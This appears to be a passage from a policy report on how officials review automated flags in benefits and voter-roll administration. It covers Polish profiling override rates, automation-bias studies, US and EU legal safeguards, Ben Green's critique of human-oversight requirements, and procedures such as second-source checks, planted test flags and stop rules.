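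Counselors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. That is consistent with the "just under 1 in 100" reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Yet 49.3% of counselors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how and were sometimes willing to do it.

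To change a profile, the counselor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect later. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone questioned a decision, but that lack of time was the more common reason for leaving profiles alone.

Counselors had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counselor. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds for each required question.

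Despite the low figure, counselors also influenced the decisions. The unemployed person couldn't see the permitted answers, so the counselor had to choose the nearest one. The list of reasons a person might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness, so one counselor recorded "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Counselors also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer, and AlgorithmWatch notes that some adjusted decisions to suit what the client wanted.

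A counselor who chooses answers with a particular profile in mind never needs to override the result, so the 0.58% counts only the disagreements that counselors recorded after the computer produced a profile. It isn't a sign of confidence in the system either, since 44% of local job centers told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work. The government decided to abolish profiling after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the system used.

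### What an override rate can show

An override is a decision that departs from what the system recommended. Suppose *w* is the wrong-flag share, *d* is the fraction of wrong flags that officials override, and *e* is the fraction of right flags they override by mistake. Then:

override rate = *wd* + (1 − *w*)*e*

If an agency publishes only the total, all three numbers remain unknown. In this invented example, three offices each handle 1,000 flags and override 10 of them.

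| Office | Wrong flags | Wrong flags overridden | Right flags overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful officials | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Poor system, overrides take too much effort | 300 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Poor system, officials have no other evidence and guess | 300 | 3 | 7 | 1% |

The first office catches every wrong flag, the second catches about 3% of them, and the third catches 1%. An auditor who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the three offices apart.

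A high override rate can also be misleading. Dutch officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare cases the risk model selected, but that figure doesn't show whether they did so in the right cases. The Kentucky judges overrode scores in a way that treated Black defendants worse.

Comparing how often officials override wrong flags and correct ones is more useful. The Allegheny fault allowed a rough comparison. Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, so they must have rejected fewer than 34% of the correct ones. This suggests they could tell mistaken labels from correct ones to some extent, though they still investigated most of the mislabeled cases. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

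Outcomes are even better evidence. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, argue that governments should judge a system by whether it helps officials achieve a policy's aims, not by the model's performance in isolation. The child-protection trial did this by counting hospital admissions. A benefits trial could compare how many eligible people lost payments and how much money was correctly recovered, with and without the flags.

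### Experts, students and paid volunteers

Whether an experiment finds over-reliance seems to depend heavily on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers earn small sums for short tasks, and had them make decisions in which they had no stake. The studies that found little or no bias gave experts work resembling their real jobs. The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate.

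*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar gap between cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public. When an AI aid gave wrong advice on an easy identification task, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The gap remained after adjusting for people's beliefs about AI, their experience with it and their results in practice rounds. Military training may explain the gap, but people who choose and win a place at West Point also differ from the public in many other ways.

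Professionals can still be prone to automation bias, because their expertise helps only when they have time to use it. The survey attributes the Mechanical Turk results to participants wanting to finish quickly and having no incentive to review the advice. A Polish counselor with four minutes per interview had some of the same reasons not to look closely.

Caseworkers are also starting to use chatbots, which answer questions about the rules instead of flagging people. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports on a randomized trial in Los Angeles in which a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Even with that average gain, wrong answers from the chatbot could have misled caseworkers on some questions they would otherwise have gotten right. In a 14-week pilot, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time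 rather than growing more dependent on it.

Caseworkers' ability to spot AI models' mistakes will matter for some time. On Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, a set of 459 questions about the US food-aid program SNAP, the leading model answered about 77% correctly. The benchmark used different questions from the Los Angeles trial, so the two results can't be combined to predict how many errors caseworkers would catch.

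### Why the real cases look so much worse

If officials can reject bad advice in a survey or on a child-abuse hotline, the scale of the failures in Michigan, Australia and Texas needs explaining. Part of the explanation is that these cases became known because they went badly, while a caseworker who dismisses a wrong flag doesn't make the news. These cases therefore can't establish how often officials over-rely on flags in general.

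Officials in the cases also had much less information than those in the studies. In the Dutch experiments, the written evaluation was on the same screen as the score, and the Allegheny workers had the call and the family's records. Many Texas registrars had no naturalization records to compare with a citizenship flag, and under its 2025 procedure, HMRC did not check payroll records until after the suspension.

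But access to evidence doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The students in Skitka's study often followed the computer's wrong prompts even though they had reliable instruments in front of them. They had to look away from another task to check the instruments, whereas participants in the teacher experiments had nothing else to do. Evidence probably helps most when officials see it without having to search for it.

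Workload is therefore also a plausible part of the explanation. Participants in the teacher experiments had only three people to judge and no queue. In the two experiments with members of the public, the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or failed an attention check. This is sensible in a survey, but it removes the participants who behaved most like hurried officials. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased over-reliance.

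Pressure doesn't always have this effect. The child-protection teams also had only minutes for each family, but the score helped them. One team member could look up records while another took notes, which a counselor alone with a client can't do.

The effect of blame is harder to test in an experiment. Participants faced no consequences for keeping a bad teacher, but a caseworker who clears a claimant later convicted of fraud may have to explain why they ignored the warning. One practitioner in *Empowering Social Service with AI* remarked that it would "eventually be clear" that the tool had recommended one thing and the worker had done another. The Polish staff's fears also suggest that blame may influence these decisions.

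Yet being answerable for a decision can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with workers who weren't officials, people followed an AI's recommendations slightly less when others could see how much they relied on it. Whether accountability increases or reduces reliance may depend on what people expect their superiors to criticize. None of these studies varied the penalty for wrongly clearing someone, so it remains a reasonable guess that blame pushes officials to accept flags. The Allegheny workers rejected a third of the mandatory labels, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval and a missed case could leave a child in danger.

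Orders from above are the main explanation for these failures. Participants in all the experiments were free to reject the advice, and the child-protection workers could do so within limits. County officials in Missouri and Texas and caseworkers in Australia often had instructions to act on flags they distrusted, and many of Michigan's fraud findings involved no official. These failures would have happened even if experiments on individual judgment found no automation bias.

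The experiments and the cases conflict less than they seem to. The experiments mostly test whether people with evidence and discretion give too much weight to a computer's output. In the worst failures, officials usually lacked either the evidence or the discretion.

None of these experiments or field studies tested election officials. The closest evidence comes from county officials in Texas and Missouri, many of whom were skeptical of the citizenship lists they received. But some of them recognized people on the lists, and in Texas in 2019 the state began withdrawing names within days. A registrar might be much more inclined to believe a routine batch of flags if it named only strangers and no one had publicly questioned it.

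## Review procedures and what is known about whether they work

In 1977 the US government compared its payroll with welfare records to find federal employees who were receiving improper payments. Agencies then ran many more of these matches, and members of Congress worried that people would lose benefits because of wrong information. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. The Congressional Research Service report *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) describes this history.

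The act sets out what an agency must establish before acting on a match. Most newer laws on automated decisions instead require a person to take part, but specify much less about what that person must establish.

### Verify, notify, wait

The act's rules are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), which contains the law as amended. An agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny someone's benefit because of a match until it has:

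1. independently verified the information;
2. sent the person a notice with its findings and an explanation of how to contest them; and
3. waited for the time to respond to run out, which is 30 days unless the benefit program has its own deadline.

The agency has to do all three, so it normally can't cut a benefit merely because someone didn't reply.

If the match concerns income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it. Averaging a yearly or quarterly total can't meet the last requirement, because it only assumes the timing. A rule like this would have prohibited Robodebt's basic method. The act probably didn't apply to Michigan's wage checks, since it covers a match only if at least one set of records belongs to a federal agency.

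The act has several exceptions. Since 1990, an agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, has been able to waive verification if the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits that the other agency paid them, and if the board has a "high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate. Ortiz notes that the White House budget office proposed guidance on these waivers in 1991 but never published a final version. Agencies can also act sooner to protect public health or safety. The act does not cover some matches, including many that use tax information and those that the Department of Health and Human Services runs to look for fraud.

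State agencies must follow the act when they use federal records to check benefits. A food-assistance regulation reprinted by FindLaw applies it to them, and the U.S. Department of Labor sent state unemployment offices instructions on complying with it. When unemployment offices check the national directory of new hires, they must agree that an entry is not conclusive evidence of a job. A federal agency must stop supplying records to another agency if it has reason to believe that agency isn't verifying them.

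Little public evidence shows how well this works. In 2014 federal auditors found that agencies disagreed about which matches the act covered, partly because the budget office's guidance was unclear. The budget office had effectively stopped reporting to Congress after Congress cut back federal reporting requirements in the 1990s.

The act doesn't seem to cover voter-roll checks, because it applies only to matches used to check eligibility for federal benefits, recover payments under those programs, or compare federal personnel records. The plaintiffs in the SAVE case asked the court to enforce the act anyway, but Sooknanan ruled for them on other grounds and left the question open. If the act does exclude voter rolls, a person has more protection when health officials use Homeland Security's citizenship data to check eligibility for an insurance plan than when a county uses it to check voter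 registration. The Supreme Court noted in September 2026 that SAVE requires unconfirmed voters to be asked for proof. That requirement gives voters notice but doesn't make the election office verify anything first.

### The right to a hearing

The US Constitution gives benefit claimants some protection even when no federal match is involved. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments, because recipients may have nothing to live on while they appeal. At the hearing, recipients can present evidence and question witnesses before an impartial official, who must give reasons for the decision. The Court thought written objections were not enough, since many recipients couldn't make their case well on paper.

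Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. A high share of wrong flags should therefore strengthen a claimant's argument for a hearing.

A hearing helps only people who ask for one. Gilman argues that individual hearings can't correct an error repeated across thousands of cases and are of little use when nobody can find out how the system works. Michigan's experience supports her first point, since its agency eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that no one had appealed.

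### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A country can authorize such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards.

An agency could evade a rule limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an official approve every flag without opening the file. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly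 always follow a risk score, though someone would have to prove that they do.

An agency can also argue that a flag only starts an investigation and is not itself a decision, as the Dutch government did about SyRI, its system for linking data to find benefit fraud. The Hague District Court nevertheless found in 2020 that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life. It struck down the legislation under the European Convention on Human Rights because nobody outside the government could check how the system selected people, and the people selected might never find out. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

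Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override or stop them. Suppliers must also keep these people aware of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this appears to be the first mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. They think the duty would be difficult to enforce, and recommend that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

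For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for benefits. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

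The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. It generally allows significant decisions to be fully automated, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health records. People must be able to learn about the decision, challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. The law treats a decision as fully automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, and just signing off on it should not count. Most of these safeguards help only after the decision, when a family may already have lost a payment.

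A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They can grant waivers, and the memorandum doesn't bind states that run their own systems.

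The AI Act and the memorandum may not cover much of the flagging in voter-roll and benefits administration. The AI Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the memorandum has a similar exclusion. A match between a voter roll and a license file may therefore fall outside both. The GDPR's wording is broader and covers any automated processing.

### Ben Green's objection

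In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies depend on. In the research he reviews, people often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and they sometimes override it in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair. Telling officials to use their judgment, or explaining the algorithm to them, doesn't reliably solve these problems.

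He thinks these policies can also do harm. A government agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have considered too unreliable, because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. When the person doesn't, the agency can blame the official, and the supplier can say the tool was only advisory.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve the system.

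The evidence gives reason to question part of Green's argument. The Allegheny hotline workers and the teams in the randomized child-protection trial used their scores fairly well, helped by other information and some freedom to disagree. Their results suggest that oversight can work under good conditions, which is compatible with Green's demand that an agency prove in advance that its oversight works.

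A human reviewer may also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including giving reasons for a decision and treating the person affected with dignity. A claimant may reasonably want to explain herself to someone, even if that person is no more accurate than the computer. But lawmakers who require a reviewer for these reasons shouldn't assume that the reviewer also protects against wrong flags.

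Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and concludes that governments should plan for their failures. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, he borrows ideas from democratic government, such as limited terms and collective decisions. His approach differs from Green's mainly in emphasis, because Laux concentrates on how to organize oversight and Green on whether the agency should have the tool at all.

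Green's alternative, requiring proof before use, also has a practical weakness, because an agency may change a procedure after testing it. HMRC changed its child benefit check after the pilot, so approval based on the pilot would have covered a procedure HMRC no longer used. The rule would have to require new proof after any important change. Amsterdam came closer to what Green wants when it abandoned Smart Check after a poor pilot, though that left its caseworkers' own biases uncorrected.

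### What to check before sending a notice

The best-supported procedure is to check a second source before contacting anyone who has been flagged, because it can contain evidence that the first source lacked. License records eventually provided such evidence in Texas, as did payroll records at HMRC. Neither case was a controlled trial, but the records cleared many people who could have been spared contact if officials had checked sooner.

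The second source has to be independent of the first, because if one database copied its citizenship entry from the other, their agreement doesn't confirm that the entry is correct. The check also takes staff time unless a computer can do most of it, and it will clear some ineligible people, such as emigrants who are still on a British payroll.

Showing officials the reason for a flag can tell them where to look. An official who sees "presented a green card in 2017" instead of "possible non-citizen" can search for a later naturalization. Showing the reason takes almost no staff time when the system only matches records. An agency can show the reasons to officials without publishing them if it worries that they will help people evade the check.

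An office shouldn't assume that a fuller explanation of a risk score will reduce over-reliance on it. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Their experiment didn't involve benefits officials, who might use an explanation better if they could check it against a file.

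Another option is to have officials record their own judgment before they see the flag, so that the flag can't influence how they read the file. In *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but participants disliked the ones that worked best.

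It is difficult to keep officials from knowing whether a file was flagged, because they usually open one only after the computer has flagged it. An office would have to mix in unflagged files, and adding one for every flagged file would double the number to read. Officials might also miss an ineligible person whom the flag would have led them to notice. There appears to be no published trial of this procedure in a voter-roll or benefits office.

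### Testing the reviewers and the list

An office can plant wrong flags among real ones to test whether its reviewers catch them. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A benefits office would need files of people it already knew to be eligible, a realistic wrong flag on each file, and a safeguard to stop any real notice from going out.

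An office can estimate how many wrong flags its reviewers reject by planting files with flags it knows are wrong, which the ordinary override rate can't show. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted wrong flags, the office can estimate that they catch 80%, with a margin of error from about 67% to 89%. Reviewing those 50 files at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. The office should also plant some correct flags, or reviewers could get a perfect result by rejecting every flag. The estimate will be too high if the planted files are easier than real ones or if staff learn to recognize them. There seems to be no published test of this kind in voter-roll or benefits work.

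Reviewers can check a random sample of unflagged people to estimate how many ineligible people the system missed. This also shows whether the flags do better than chance. The practice is well established in benefits administration, where US unemployment agencies audit random samples of paid and denied claims. If 5% of unflagged claims contain an error, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 50 with errors.

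Random sampling works much less well for voter rolls. In the hypothetical state described earlier, the match missed 100 ineligible voters among nearly 5 million, or about one in 50,000. A random sample of 1,000 would probably find none of them. Sampling also intrudes on people nobody had reason to suspect, so an office should check records it already holds rather than demand documents from them.

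Publishing the share of flags that prove wrong would let outsiders compare systems and notice when one gets worse. The office would need to report separately how many flags it had shown to be right, shown to be wrong, and left unresolved. Otherwise it could count a flag as correct whenever the person didn't reply. This takes little extra work if staff record outcomes properly, but officials worried about a bad figure might become slower to admit mistakes.

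It's uncertain how much publication would change an agency's behavior. Dutch cities already publish registers describing their algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found such registers either too sparse to be useful or too technical for most citizens. That research also suggests that compiling a register can make an agency take stock of its systems and their risks. De Troya's team worked with eight people from a municipality, civil society groups and ombudsman offices to map a tool used to assess welfare eligibility. They identified hazards that the register alone didn't reveal, including wrongful denials and decisions that people couldn't contest. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of what a register can leave out than of what publication achieves. Publishing the share of flags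 that were wrong might be more useful to an ombudsman or a journalist than to most claimants.

### Silence and stopping

Some offices could keep a person's registration or payment in place when the person doesn't answer a letter, until they have other evidence. This would protect eligible people who don't reply. In Wisconsin, most of the people known to have been wrongly flagged didn't. The federal notice-and-wait rule for voters who may have moved is a partial version of this policy.

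The harm from leaving an ineligible person in place depends on whether they keep a voter registration or a benefit. A non-citizen or former resident who stays on the voter roll may never try to vote. But if an office keeps paying 200 ineligible claimants $300 a month for three more months, it spends $180,000 that it may not recover. A benefits office might reasonably pause payments to someone who repeatedly fails to respond, after it has checked another source and tried another way to reach them. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing these policies.

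A stop rule limits the damage from a bad list by fixing in advance when the office will stop using it. Suppose the office checks 50 flags at random and stops if more than five are wrong. If 30% of the whole list is wrong, the office will almost certainly stop. If 10% is wrong, the chance of stopping is 38%. If 5% is wrong, the office has about a 4% chance of stopping by bad luck.

While the list is on hold, some ineligible people will keep their registration or benefit. The rule also works only if staff can determine whether each person in the sample is eligible. The rule seems to be untested in these offices, though several of the earlier cases suggest it could be useful. In Alabama, for instance, staff checking a sample of 50 would have found within a couple of days that most of the flags were wrong.

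### A thousand flags and fifty hours

All these procedures draw on the same limited staff time. Checking 1,000 flags at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. An office with only 50 hours could check 150 of them, or it could spend three minutes on every flag, which may be enough to glance at a record but not to call another agency.

The table compares the choices for an invented list with 300 wrong flags. It assumes that a full check clears 80% of wrong flags and a three-minute check clears 20%. The office sends a notice to everyone it doesn't clear, and 40% of the eligible people who get one don't answer and are removed. For simplicity, the table also assumes that the office never clears an ineligible person by mistake and removes every ineligible person it notifies.

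| What the office does | Staff hours | Eligible people removed | Ineligible people removed | Flags left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every flag fully | 333 | 24 | 700 | 0 |
| Checks 150 and holds the rest | 50 | 4 | 105 | 850 |
| Spends three minutes on each | 50 | 96 | 700 | 0 |
| Checks 150 and sends notices to the rest unchecked | 50 | 106 | 700 | 0 |

Without any checks, the office would remove 120 eligible people, so the three-minute review prevents only 24 of those removals. The office could still truthfully report that a person had reviewed every flag, which is the kind of false reassurance Green describes.

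Holding the unchecked flags protects eligible people best, but 595 ineligible people meanwhile stay on the list. If the office has 50 hours a month, it will take nearly seven months to finish, and some of the records will be out of date by then. If an automated search of a second source cleared 60% of the wrong flags before staff saw them, staff would still need about 273 hours to check the remaining 820.

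The office would do better to spend the first 17 hours checking 50 flags at random. With 30% of the list wrong, it should find about 15 wrong flags, far more than the stop rule allows. It can then send the list back with this evidence and ask for a better match. Missouri's counties in effect got one when the state replaced their SAVE lists with much shorter ones.

The office needs permission to hold flags for further checks. Texas can withhold money from counties that are slow to act on its lists, so a registrar there who holds 850 flags may be putting the county's funding at risk.
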